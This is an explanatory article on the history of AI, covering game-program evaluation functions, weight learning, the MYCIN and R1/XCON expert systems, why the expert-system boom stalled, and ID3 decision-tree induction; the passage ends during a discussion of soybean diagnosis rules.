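# From Hand-Coded Expertise to Learned Models: Expert Systems, Game Programs and the Deep-Learning Breakthrough

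## What separates a hand-coded program from a learned one?

A program that plays checkers, transcribes speech or labels photographs needs knowledge of its task. People can write that knowledge into the program as explicit instructions, in which case the program is hand-coded. Or they can write a general procedure that adjusts numbers or rules inside the program until its output fits a set of examples, or until it wins more games. The program then contains a learned model. Artificial intelligence (AI), the branch of computing that builds such programs, relied mainly on hand-coding in the 1970s and on learning by the end of the 2010s.

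Nilsson (1998), in *Introduction to Machine Learning*, defines learning broadly as any change a machine makes to its structure, program or data that improves its expected future performance. His reasons for building such machines are mostly practical. People can often supply examples of a task, such as recordings paired with the sentences spoken in them, without being able to state the relation between the two. Some tasks also involve more knowledge than anyone would want to write down.

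Hardly any real program is purely one thing or the other, so it helps to take one apart.

### Rules, features and weights

A rule is an if-then statement. The university lecture slides *Intro to Machine Learning* give one for checkers: if a double jump is available, make it. Such a rule either applies or doesn't, but most of what makes a checkers position good is a matter of degree, so game programs tend to use features and weights.

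A feature is a measured property of the input. In checkers, one feature might be the piece lead (the program's pieces minus the opponent's) and another the mobility lead (the program's legal moves minus the opponent's). Counting pieces is easy, but outside games, features can be hard to obtain. Dhar (2023), in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a medical scan. Before learning programs could work on raw images, somebody had to describe the scan in terms such as "inflammation" or "large spots on the liver".

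A weight, also called a parameter, is a number that sets how much a feature counts. The program multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results to get a score. When the score measures how good a game position is, the formula that produces it is called an evaluation function.

A game program needs such a score because it can't play every line out to the end. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) pointed out that every chess position has an exact value, +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and that a machine could in principle find it by trying all continuations. With about 30 legal moves per position and games of about 40 moves a side, there are about 10<sup>120</sup> continuations from the opening. A machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move.

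So the program looks a few moves ahead, which is called search, and scores the positions it reaches. The usual method assumes that the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program. In Shannon's illustration, the program has three possible moves, and the opponent's best replies to them lead to positions worth +1, −7 and −6. The program plays the first move, even if one of the others would have led to a much better position against a careless opponent. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that the chess, checkers and Othello programs he worked on as a student all combined a search function with an evaluation function.

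### One step of learning

Suppose a checkers program scores positions like this:

score = 1.0 × piece lead + 0.1 × mobility lead

A person picked both weights by feel. Shannon also gave mobility a weight of 0.1 in his chess formula, and called the number "merely the writer's rough estimate". Suppose the program reaches a position where it is one piece ahead but has four fewer legal moves than its opponent. The score is 1.0 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.6, which is mildly favourable. The program then loses the game, which counts as −1.

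An error-correction rule uses that result to change the weights. First it takes the error, the right answer minus the program's answer: −1 − 0.6 = −1.6. Then it adds to each weight the product of the error, the feature's value and a small constant, the learning rate, which is 0.05 here:

- piece weight: 1.0 + 0.05 × (−1.6) × 1 = 0.92
- mobility weight: 0.1 + 0.05 × (−1.6) × (−4) = 0.42

With the new weights, the same position scores 0.92 × 1 + 0.42 × (−4) = −0.76. The program now rates it as bad, and most of the error is gone. The mobility weight moved four times as far as the piece weight because the mobility lead was four times as large and so had contributed more to the error. Mitchell (1997) gives this rule for checkers, with a longer list of features, in the slides to his machine learning textbook.

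The learning rate matters because too large a value can make a step overshoot. At 0.1 instead of 0.05, the same step would have overshot −1 and moved the score to −2.12, which is further from −1 than zero is.

The step also changes the score of every other position in which either side has a lead. For example, the score of a position with a piece lead of +2 and a mobility lead of −3 drops from 1.7 to 0.58, though the program may never have encountered it. Learning is useful because corrections carry over to other positions in this way, but bad corrections carry over too. If the original position really was good and the program lost because of a mistake ten moves later, the correction has made the formula worse. Taking small steps over a great many games lets such errors cancel out.

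It is also hard to say what the right value for a mid-game position is. Mitchell defines it as the value of the best final position the program can reach if both sides play perfectly. He notes that this definition is correct but impractical, because computing the value would mean solving the game. Instead, he uses the program's own score for the position at its next turn as the target for the current one. Only final positions get their values from the rules, and these values spread back to earlier positions as the program plays.

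A person still chose both features. If the program keeps losing because it leaves its back row open, playing more games won't help, since no setting of these two weights can represent that weakness.

### Training data, test data and generalisation

A learned program sets its weights from examples called training data. A good fit to these examples proves little, because a program could store each one with its answer. Developers therefore hold back other examples, the test data, to measure the program on. A program that does well on the test data generalises.

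In a medical example from Mitchell's slides, a learning program produced 18 rules from 9,714 pregnancy records, each with 215 features. One rule gives a 0.6 probability of an emergency Caesarean for a woman with no previous vaginal delivery, an abnormal second-trimester ultrasound and a badly positioned baby at admission. Of the women who met these conditions, 26 of 41 (63%) in the training data and 12 of 20 (60%) in the test data had the operation. The rule held up, although with only 20 test cases, one operation more or less would change the test figure by five percentage points.

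Nilsson argues that fitting old examples does not by itself help a program with new ones. Suppose each input consists of three yes-or-no features and the answer is also yes or no. There are 8 possible inputs and 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 possible functions from inputs to answers. Each training example rules out half of the remaining functions, so four are left after six examples. For each of the two unseen inputs, two of these functions give yes and two give no, so the examples provide no basis for choosing an answer.

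Restricting the allowed functions in advance can determine the answers for inputs outside the training set. If the 8 inputs are drawn as the corners of a cube, one such restriction allows only functions for which a flat plane can separate the "yes" corners from the "no" corners. In Nilsson's example, six training cases then leave exactly one function, which determines the answers for the two remaining corners. Nilsson calls such a restriction bias, in a technical sense unrelated to prejudice, and concludes that "useful learning without bias is impossible".

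The weighted sum in the checkers example is a bias of this kind. It treats one extra legal move as worth the same to a player with twelve pieces as to a player with two. That is probably false, but it lets the program apply what it learns in one position to others. So every learned program has something built into it, and programs differ in how much is built in and how specific it is to the task.

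### Four separate choices

At least four parts of a program can each be hand-coded or learned, in almost any combination: the features, the form of the function, its weights, and the search.

The first difference is where the features come from. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) described a program that set its own weights and picked which 16 features to use at any one time, but it picked them from a list of 38 that Samuel had drawn up. He had found no satisfactory way to make the program generate features for itself. In a neural network, a model made of layers of simple units joined by weights, the inner layers can compute features of the raw input that nobody specified.

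A function can have the same form whether a person or a program fills it in. A program derived Mitchell's Caesarean rule from records, though the rule looks like something an obstetrician might have dictated. Shannon's chess formula resembles a learned model because it has a coefficient on every term, but a person supplied all the numbers.

Weights used to come from either a person's judgement or a fit to data, but recent work has added a third source. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026), a large language model (a neural network trained on text) wrote every weight of small game-playing networks from the rules of each game alone, without training those networks. Such a network is hard to classify as hand-coded or learned, because its weights come from reasoning about the game, as Shannon's did, but the language model doing the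 reasoning is itself learned. What a language model can write still depends on the form of the program. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) tested models on writing strategies for three miniature Atari games, both as Python code and directly as the weights of a network with roughly 20,000 of them. Models could write the strategies as code before they could write them as weights.

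Search is the part people kept writing by hand the longest. The chess program Stockfish made a small neural network its main evaluation function in 2020, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) recounts, and dropped the last of its handwritten evaluation in 2023, but it kept its conventional search throughout. The zero-shot study shows how much search contributes on its own. Some of the model-written networks in that study played very badly, and when the researchers gave an opponent the same evaluation plus two plies of search (one move and one reply), that opponent won every game.

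Language models now write search procedures too. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had a group of models devise search methods in C++, along with scoring heuristics for particular games. The methods consistently rated near the top in a comparison with 15 established ones.

| Program | Features | Form | Weights or conditions | Search |
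|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon's chess design | A person | Weighted sum | A person's estimate | A person |
| Two-feature checkers example | A person | Weighted sum | Fitted to game results | A person |
| Mitchell's Caesarean rule | The designers of the patient record | If-then rule | Fitted to records | None |
| Stockfish since 2023 | Mostly the network | Neural network | Fitted to data | People |
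| Networks in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* | A language model | Neural network | A language model, without training | None |

People picked the form in every row, including the last.

### A short chronology

Machine learning is nearly as old as AI. Samuel finished his first learning checkers program in 1955, and later in the decade Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, an image-recognition machine with 512 adjustable weights. But from the 1960s to the 1980s, mainstream AI used symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit statements and rules. They led to the expert systems of the 1980s, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow task. Symbolic methods "owed nothing whatsoever to statistics or probability", according to Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*. Work on learning continued, much of it in engineering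 schools and under the name of pattern recognition. Statistical methods spread from the 1980s, and by about 1992 they had entered the mainstream of language research. Neural networks drew brief attention in the mid-1990s but stayed marginal until the 2010s, when deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, became dominant. By 2023, according to Communications of the ACM's *Conjoined Twins*, "AI" referred almost exclusively to neural networks trained on large collections of data. In Dhar's account, people first stopped writing the rules and wrote only the features, and then stopped writing most of the features as well.

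## How did expert systems work, and why did they stall?

Expert systems grew out of DENDRAL, a program that Joshua Lederberg and Edward Feigenbaum started at Stanford University in the mid-1960s. DENDRAL worked out the structure of an unknown organic compound from the fragments that a mass spectrometer recorded. It was the first AI program to emphasise specialised knowledge over general problem-solving methods, according to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*. The team eventually rewrote much of its chemistry as if-then rules, called production rules.

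MYCIN followed at Stanford in the early 1970s and advised on infections. R1, begun at Carnegie Mellon University in 1978, worked out how to assemble computers. Both programs kept their rules in a knowledge base, separate from the general inference engine that selected the rules to apply and their order, but they ran their rules in opposite directions.

### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

MYCIN helped physicians choose antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis, often before a laboratory had identified the organism. In *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, van Melle gives a typical rule: if the organism is gram-negative (the result of a staining test), rod-shaped and anaerobic, there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*. The original program had 200 rules, according to *Details of the Consultation System*, and the number later grew to about 500.

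The engine used backward chaining, starting from a question and searching for rules that could answer it. To identify the organism that grew in a blood sample, for example, it fetched every rule that drew a conclusion about the organism's identity, including the *Bacteroides* rule. To apply that rule, it needed the stain, the shape and the oxygen requirement. If one of these was missing, finding it became a new question, and the engine searched for rules that could answer it. If no rule could, MYCIN prompted the physician for the information. If the physician didn't know, the engine skipped the rule that needed it and tried the next.

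MYCIN also skipped any rule with a condition it had already found to be false. In one consultation, a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus. MYCIN's explanation was that Rule 33 could have led to streptococcus, but the rule required a round organism and this one wasn't round.

To answer a question like that, MYCIN had to search its rules for any that could have applied and work out why it had not used them. Explaining its current line of reasoning was simpler, because the engine kept a record of the rules it was using. When MYCIN asked whether the laboratory had added penicillinase (an enzyme that breaks down penicillin) to a culture, the user could type WHY. MYCIN answered that this would help show whether the organism was a contaminant. A second WHY brought up the rule that used this fact to judge whether the patient had a significant disease, and a third brought up the rule that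 decided which organisms needed treatment. Typing HOW showed where a fact had come from. MYCIN couldn't give the medical reason behind a rule, because nobody had entered it.

### Certainty factors

Few medical rules hold without exception, so MYCIN attached a certainty factor to every fact, from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). When a rule had several conditions, the engine took the lowest of their certainty factors and multiplied it by the rule's strength. If the stain and shape are certain but the oxygen requirement has a certainty of 0.5, the *Bacteroides* rule contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

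Often several rules support the same conclusion. University of Texas at Austin's *Certainty Factor Combination* gives the formula for two positive values:

combined = old + new × (1 − old)

If one rule supports a conclusion at 0.6 and another at 0.4, their combined support is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76. The second rule closes 40% of the gap between 0.6 and certainty. Taking the rules in the other order gives 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6, which is also 0.76, so the order doesn't matter.

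The formula treats every rule as new evidence, even when rules overlap. Fever and a high white cell count both reflect how severe an infection is, so two rules that use them may partly count the same thing twice. With enough rules, the total approaches certainty however weak each rule is. Ten rules at 0.4, for example, give 0.994. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the MYCIN team's retrospective, concedes that many small pieces of evidence would push every hypothesis to 0.99. To limit this, the engine disregarded anything that did not rise above 0.2. Two rules at 0.1 combine to only 0.19, so MYCIN would not consider the organism further.

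The mathematics behind the numbers was also faulty. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* showed that their original definition is inconsistent with the way MYCIN combined them. The team came to regard them as a mixture of how likely an organism was and how dangerous it would be not to treat it. Later, Heckerman and Shortliffe, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, recommended belief networks, a similar representation with a firm basis in probability theory. (Shortliffe had written MYCIN's first version as a doctoral project.)

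The flaw seems to have done little harm in MYCIN's own task. Its experts needed only four or five levels of strength, and the team found that the advice did not depend on precise values. MYCIN also rarely had to identify a single organism. In one sample consultation, it ended with four candidates and recommended one drug, gentamicin, that covered all of them.

### The blinded test of MYCIN's advice

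An earlier evaluation had been hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the program and disagreed about the best treatment. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* describes a study, published in 1979, in which Yu, Fagan and colleagues hid the source of the advice. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five Stanford infectious disease specialists, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed a treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, then put the ten prescriptions for each case in a standard format and random order.

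Eight specialists from other institutions, who had all published on managing meningitis, then judged every prescription. They did not know that one of the prescribers was a computer. Each judge counted a prescription as acceptable if it was equivalent to their own or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable (of 80 ratings) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
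|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Postdoctoral fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Physicians who treated the patients | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 55.5% on average (42.5–62.5%) | 4.4 on average | 0 or 1 each |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN narrowly came first, with 52 acceptable ratings to the best Stanford specialist's 50. Yu and colleagues found a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers as a group, but the low scores of the student and the resident could largely explain it. The study therefore supports the claim that MYCIN matched specialists on these cases, but not that it outperformed them. With only ten patients, it could hardly have shown more. The judges accepted barely half of the specialists' prescriptions, which suggests there was little agreement on the right treatment.

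The summaries also made MYCIN's task easier, because people had already examined the patients and written down the findings. The study did not measure whether physicians would use the program, and they never did. The team stopped developing its infectious disease knowledge base in 1978 without trying MYCIN on a ward. A consultation took 50 or 60 typed answers, some about laboratory results already stored on other computers in the same building. Physicians couldn't enter information they thought important until the program prompted them for it. MYCIN also needed computers that hospitals did not have. *Major Lessons from This Work* says the team had naively expected high performance on a real medical problem to be enough for adoption.

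### R1 and forward chaining

The computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) had a more tractable problem. Customers ordered its VAX computers from a long list of parts, and many orders left out essential parts or included incompatible ones. Technical editors checked each order by hand. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) reports that DEC had tried three times to automate the job with conventional programs and failed. The fourth attempt was R1, written by John McDermott and known inside DEC as XCON.

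R1 used forward chaining, which means it worked from the data, in this case the customer's order, towards a conclusion. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes a cycle that the engine repeated until it had configured the whole machine. The engine compared the rules' conditions with a working memory that held the order and the partial design, then picked one matching rule and carried out its action. This changed the memory, so different rules matched in the next cycle.

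One rule deals with placing modules in a backplane, a board with slots. If the current module connects terminals, has no panel space yet, and fits into the free slots of a suitable backplane, the rule switches the program to checking for panel space. Rules about panel space can then match in the next cycle.

Each direction suited its task. MYCIN had a list of 120 organisms and could gather evidence about each, while R1 had to arrange about 90 components, and nobody could list all the possible arrangements in advance. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the MYCIN framework worked well for diagnosis and classification but not for construction or planning.

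R1 needed hardly any of the search that a chess program depends on. At nearly every step, its rules contained enough knowledge to extend the design in a way that would not have to be undone. The exception was arranging modules along one of the machine's data connections, where R1 sometimes tried several sequences. Processing an average customer order took 1,056 rule firings and 2.5 minutes of processor time.

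DEC tested R1 on 50 orders in October and November 1979. Six experts spent one to two hours on each order and found 12 faulty pieces of knowledge. After McDermott corrected the rules, R1 configured all 50 orders correctly. That second result is weak evidence of how R1 would handle new orders, since the corrections were based on these same 50. The 12 faults are the more useful figure, and by that count R1 was already good but not reliable enough to run unchecked.

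R1 had 772 rules in June 1980, according to McDermott's paper. Of these, 480 were about configuration, and the rest held more general knowledge needed to apply them. This resolves a disagreement over the size of the first release, which *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, puts at 480 rules and *R1 And Beyond*, by Polit, who worked at DEC, puts at about 750.

### How XCON grew

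R1 needed ongoing maintenance, so DEC put together a group, mostly of engineers who had no background in AI and did not know the language R1 was written in. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over. By then the program had about 1,000 rules. Polit gives 2,500 a few years later, Bobrow and colleagues give about 3,500 in 1986, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gives 6,200.

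New products account for only part of this growth. Of the rules DEC had added to XCON by 1986, Bobrow and colleagues attribute about 35% to new types of computer and 15% to new duties such as laying out cables. The other half refined what the system already did.

The program was worth the trouble. By 1986 it configured over 97% of VAX-11 orders, and DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Its configurations were also more uniform than the editors', which let DEC tune its factory to them.

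But about half of the 6,200 rules changed every year, or about 12 every working day, and Soloway and colleagues reported that changing them was getting harder. DEC was already writing a successor in a new language, RIME, mainly to make maintenance easier. By 1989 it had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems, according to Communications of the ACM.

Those 59 people would have cost less than $12 million a year even at $200,000 each, far more than a programmer earned at the time. DEC could afford that because it sold thousands of complicated machines, but a company that wanted to automate a task done by ten people could not.

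### Getting knowledge out of experts

Most of the work of building an expert system went into gathering and refining its knowledge. Knowledge engineers interviewed specialists, turned the answers into rules, ran test cases, and went back to the specialists when the program got one wrong. Feigenbaum held that a few hundred well-chosen rules would bring a program to the level of a professional. *Major Lessons from This Work* called acquiring that knowledge "the critical bottleneck".

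Collecting and correcting R1's rules took months. McDermott spent five or six days learning the basics from experts, read two manuals repeatedly, and in about four months had a program with fewer than 200 rules about configuration. It handled simple orders but made many mistakes on complex ones, so he spent another four months showing its output to experts and asking what was wrong. Each criticism led him to a faulty rule, which he changed or split in two, and the program's knowledge of configuration almost tripled.

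The MYCIN team also found that experts could criticise a program's handling of a specific case more easily than they could state rules in the abstract. This fits the philosopher Michael Polanyi's earlier argument that people have tacit knowledge, meaning that they know more than they can tell. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, applied a similar argument to expert systems. In his view, beginners follow rules but experts recognise what a situation calls for from long experience, so an expert who gives an interviewer rules is describing how a beginner works.

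MYCIN's test results count against the strong form of that argument, because a program made only of stated rules chose treatments about as well as specialists did, even if the specialists didn't think in those rules. Some of MYCIN's experts felt that writing rules had made their own decisions more consistent. The argument does explain why expert systems took so much work to build. If experts can recognise a wrong answer but can't produce the missing rule when asked, someone has to run case after case until the mistakes show up.

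Expert systems were harder to build when they drew on more than one expert. At Xerox, the team that built Pride, a program for designing the paper path in copiers, found the relevant knowledge scattered among engineers with different specialities. Some could produce plausible designs but not analyse them, and others mainly analysed their colleagues' designs. The MYCIN team had no tool for reconciling experts who used different concepts, and it appointed one person, a knowledge base "czar", to keep the rules consistent.

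Researchers tried to do without the knowledge engineer. Stanford's TEIRESIAS program helped experts find and correct MYCIN's faulty rules themselves, but *Major Lessons from This Work* judges such attempts largely unsuccessful. The Stanford team considered having a program read journal articles, but concluded that preparing the articles would take as much thought as writing the rules. It lacked the resources to try learning rules from cases, though other researchers were already comparing rules learned this way with those written by experts.

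### Brittleness and interacting rules

An expert system could fail badly just outside the area its rules covered, a weakness known as brittleness. As a trick, the computer scientist John McCarthy once told MYCIN that a culture came from the amniotic fluid of a male patient, and MYCIN accepted this. It had a rule that male patients are not pregnant, but evidently nothing that connected amniotic fluid with pregnancy. A person would make that connection without having learned it as a rule of infectious disease medicine.

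Bobrow and colleagues call MYCIN a shallow system because most of its chains of reasoning were short. They add that it had no model of how a disease causes symptoms or how a treatment works. MYCIN's knowledge base represented definitions, statistical correlations and causal relations in the same way. That made the rules quick to write and fast to run, but the program had no other way to reason when no rule fitted. The rules also contained no information about when they stopped being valid.

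Adding rules can make a system less brittle, but it can also disrupt the existing rules. Rules were appealing because they were supposed to be modular, so that people could add, delete or change one without disturbing the rest. This held fairly well for small programs. In a forward-chaining system, however, each rule acts on a memory that other rules have changed, and a new rule may match in situations that an old one used to handle. At DEC, interactions between new and earlier rules sometimes forced the maintainers to redesign a whole set.

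The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of rules. R1's 772 rules formed about 300,000 pairs, and XCON's 6,200 formed about 19 million. In nearly all of these pairs, the rules never affected each other. In 1980, a typical R1 rule could directly follow only about three others. But anyone changing a rule had to know which pairs mattered, and the program contained no list of them.

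MYCIN had a less obvious version of the same problem. Some of the people who wrote its rules set the strength of each rule on its own, while others first compared it with all the rules that used similar evidence or reached similar conclusions. Comparing was safer because certainty factors could double-count evidence, but it meant that a new rule was no longer an independent piece of knowledge.

### Cyc

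Douglas Lenat thought that expert systems needed vastly more knowledge to overcome their brittleness. His Cyc project, begun in the mid-1980s at an American industry consortium, set out to write down the everyday knowledge they lacked. Lenat estimated that writing down an encyclopedia's worth would take about 2,000 person-years. After that, the program was supposed to be able to learn the rest by reading.

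Cyc did not reach that point, partly because a single consistent knowledge base proved impossible to develop, according to Communications of the ACM. The project moved to a private company in 1994, and its knowledge base has since grown to 30 million rules, almost 5,000 times as many as XCON had in 1987. Cyc is the largest trial of the idea that a collection of hand-written knowledge could work, and even at that size it still needed people to write the rules. But one project can't prove that no such collection could have worked.

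### Why the boom ended

Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, cites a common estimate that companies were investing around $1 billion a year in expert systems in 1985. The consultancy Butler Cox (1987) called expert systems "an opportunity for business now" and prescribed actions for managers to take at once. Governments also spent heavily. Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, and in 1983 the US defence research agency DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative, promising self-driving military vehicles, among other things.

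At a conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale University (not the McDermott who wrote R1) warned that excessive expectations could lead to an "AI Winter" in which start-ups would fail and funding would disappear. Much of this happened within a few years. DARPA abandoned its vehicle project at the end of 1987 and turned towards high-performance numerical computing. Makers of specialised computers for Lisp, the main programming language of AI, lost their market to cheaper general-purpose workstations. Most of the companies that sold tools for building expert systems struggled or closed.

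Their customers fared better. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), a trade newsletter's annual review, estimated that several hundred medium-sized to large expert systems and several thousand smaller ones were in operation. But vendors had sold only about 4,500 mid-priced development tools in 1989, compared with the 7,000 the newsletter had predicted. The newsletter admitted to "a less than scientific methodology", and it presumably knew that its readers had an interest in good news when it forecast that 1991 and 1992 would be even better. However, it also reported its own failed predictions, which makes the contrast between users and vendors believable. In Britain, d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins's report, based on a survey for the government's Alvey programme, also found working systems, most of them simple. They agreed with an industry analyst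 that American workstations had made little impression on British business.

The best evidence on what became of the systems comes from Gill's *Early Expert Systems* (1995), which used a telephone survey to trace an important subset of the commercial systems listed in a 1987 catalogue. About a third were still thriving in 1992. Most of the others had fallen into disuse because users had not accepted them, the developers had left, the move from development to maintenance had gone wrong, or the company had changed its priorities. Poor performance and poor financial returns were generally not the cause.

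Gill classes these causes as managerial, and they count against the idea that expert systems simply gave bad advice. But losing a developer does more damage when a program needs constant changes and is hard for anyone else to change, as XCON was. So some of Gill's managerial problems probably had technical causes. It is also hard to judge how bad a one-third survival rate was without a comparable figure for ordinary business software from the same years.

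Another survey, *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)*, found published records of 440 systems in use and described them as indispensable. Companies seldom publish papers about systems they have abandoned, so the survey is better evidence of what expert systems could do than of how long they lasted.

Each commercial explanation covers a different part of the collapse. Cheap workstations ruined the Lisp machine companies but helped anyone who wanted to run an expert system. Cuts in public funding hurt research laboratories more than insurance companies. Inflated promises help explain why investors left so quickly. Gill notes that a market once forecast at $4 billion turned out to be about a tenth of that size. None of these factors would stop a company from using a program that was cheap to keep up to date.

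A comparison with relational databases in Communications of the ACM supports the same conclusion. These databases, which store information in linked tables, came to market at about the same time as expert systems, and they also came from research laboratories through start-ups with university connections. They too had been a bold and disputed idea, but they became standard equipment in business. The article attributes the different outcome to skills. Companies bought expert systems to automate expertise, then found that they had to hire new experts to maintain them, when a shortage of AI specialists had driven up wages.

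Tool vendors had misjudged which part of an expert system was expensive. They sold empty systems, with an inference engine but no rules, so the buyer still had to pay for the knowledge, which according to Senator was the main expense. The finished program then often handled only a small part of a professional's work. Even a program that diagnosed perfectly would not have saved doctors much time, because they spend little of their day on diagnosis.

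The evidence favours a technical explanation for the stall, that expert systems were hard to maintain rather than inaccurate. Hand-written knowledge was expensive to obtain and went out of date, and few people could update it. The commercial shocks explain the timing and steepness of the decline.

### What survived, and the comparison with language models

Rules remained in use after expert systems stalled. Senator describes how Oracle and other database systems added rule processing as an ordinary feature, and how tools for building expert systems moved to personal computers. Putting rules in the database suited large companies, where several people may handle the same airline reservation over a number of days and the database has to stay central. Programmers now tend to call such rules business logic and don't think of them as AI. Senator gives examples rather than a count, so it is unclear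 how much of today's rule-based software descends from expert systems and how much would have existed anyway.

Senator compares the 1980s with the current boom in large language models, which he describes as another way to capture knowledge, this time from text on the internet. The current boom is far bigger. The main American AI conference had eight papers with "expert" or "expert system" in their titles in 1980, and 264 that named language models in 2025. Corporate investment in AI exceeded $252 billion in 2024. Senator sees three possible endings: disillusionment, as with expert systems; a slow deflation, after which the models become one tool among many; or a transformation on the scale of the internet. He hopes for the second and does not rule out the third. He also cites an estimate that 95% of companies' generative AI trials were failing, but that figure is from 2025 and the models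 have improved greatly since.

The commercial parts of the comparison are stronger than the technical ones. Both booms involved high expectations and dependence on special hardware, although that hardware now comes from some of the world's richest companies and not from small firms selling to laboratories. The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, which did most to hold back expert systems, does not apply in the same form to language models, because nobody has to interview a specialist for each fact that a model picks up from text. But that knowledge is uncurated and may be wrong. It is also spread across so many weights that people can hardly examine it, whereas MYCIN's developers could look for the rule responsible for a mistake and rewrite it.

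## Did learned rules beat experts' own rules?

Quinlan (1986) wrote in *Induction of Decision Trees* that interviewing a specialist typically produced a few rules a day, while an expert system for a complex task could need thousands. Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, put the rate at one working rule a day. Shapiro thought experts who struggled to explain their decisions could still train an apprentice by showing one example after another.

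Rule induction gives those examples to a program, which works out rules that fit them. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, promoted it as a way round the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck and expected it to have commercial uses. In the experiments that compared them, learned rules usually did better than the rules people had stated, but the evidence that they did better than the experts' own judgement is much weaker.

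### How ID3 chooses a question

Quinlan's program ID3 turns examples into a decision tree, a set of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. Each path through the tree amounts to an if-then rule. The questions are about features, which Quinlan calls attributes, and each training example lists its feature values and the right verdict.

To choose the first question, ID3 measures how mixed the examples are. With two possible verdicts, the measure is

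entropy = −p log<sub>2</sub> p − q log<sub>2</sub> q

where p and q are the shares of examples with each verdict. Entropy is 0 when all the examples have the same verdict and 1 bit when they split evenly. A question divides the examples into groups. ID3 averages the entropy of these groups, weighted by their size, and subtracts the result from the entropy it started with. The difference is the information gain.

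Suppose there are eight chess positions, four lost and four safe, so the entropy is 1 bit. ID3 can ask one of two questions:

- Question A produces a group with three lost positions and one safe one, and a group with one lost and three safe. Each group has an entropy of 0.81, so the gain is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits.
- Question B produces a group with two lost positions and no safe ones, and a group with two lost and four safe. The first group has an entropy of 0 and the second 0.92. The weighted average is 6/8 × 0.92 = 0.69, so the gain is 0.31 bits.

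ID3 chooses question B. If the program stopped there and classified each group by its majority, either question would misclassify two of the eight positions. But B gives two positions their final classification, so ID3 only has to repeat the procedure on the other six.

ID3 never compares whole trees, which makes it fast but means it can miss a simpler one. Quinlan reports that it found correct trees for training sets of up to 30,000 examples and 50 features.

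### Quinlan's chess endgames

Quinlan developed ID3 in response to a challenge from Michie. In the chess endgame of king and rook against king and knight, a program had to decide from features of the position alone whether the side with the knight would lose within a fixed number of plies. Quinlan's induced rules for losses within two and three plies were perfectly accurate and, according to Shapiro, ran five times as fast as the best rules people had written for the task.

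A computer can work out the true result of every position in so small an endgame. Shapiro points out that when the training examples include every possible case, an induced rule is a compact replacement for the facts and doesn't have to predict anything new. Quinlan's perfectly accurate rule therefore shows that induction can produce a smaller and faster program than a person can, but not that it can generalise.

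Quinlan separately tested how well the learned trees generalised. In one chess task, 49 yes-or-no features reduced 1.4 million positions to 715 distinct combinations. Trees built from a random fifth of these combinations correctly classified over 84% of the rest. Always choosing the more common class would have scored about 65%. In a simpler task with 1,987 combinations, the trees were 98% accurate.

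Whoever chose the 49 features decided which differences between positions could be ignored, and that choice reduced 1.4 million positions to 715 combinations of feature values before ID3 was run. If two positions with different results had shared the same feature values, no tree using those features could have distinguished them.

Shapiro found that people had to supply more than features to get rules they could understand. When ID3 built a single tree for a harder endgame, even chess experts couldn't understand it. So Shapiro had experts break each endgame into smaller problems, and the program learned a separate tree for each from their examples. Danny Kopec, a former Scottish champion, provided examples for an ending with a white pawn one step from promotion against a rook. The resulting rules were correct on positions that players of international master standard find difficult, and people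 could follow them.

### The soybean comparison

The best-known comparison of experts' stated rules with learned rules concerned soybean diseases. It first appeared in 1980, and a journal later reprinted it (Michalski and Chilausky, 1999). *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) describes the program that used both sets of rules. The program made its diagnoses from symptoms that a grower could see in the field without a microscope.

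One set of rules came from plant pathologists' descriptions of how they made a diagnosis. These rules gave significant conditions a combined weight of 0.8 and confirmatory conditions a combined weight of 0.2. The rule for powdery mildew has three significant conditions: the month is August or September, the leaves are abnormal, and there is mildew on their upper surface. Its two confirmatory conditions are low rainfall and a normal or higher temperature. A plant that meets all of these except low rainfall scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If that plant's mildew is on the lower surface instead, the score falls to about 0.63, which is below the cut-off of 0.65, and the program drops the diagnosis.

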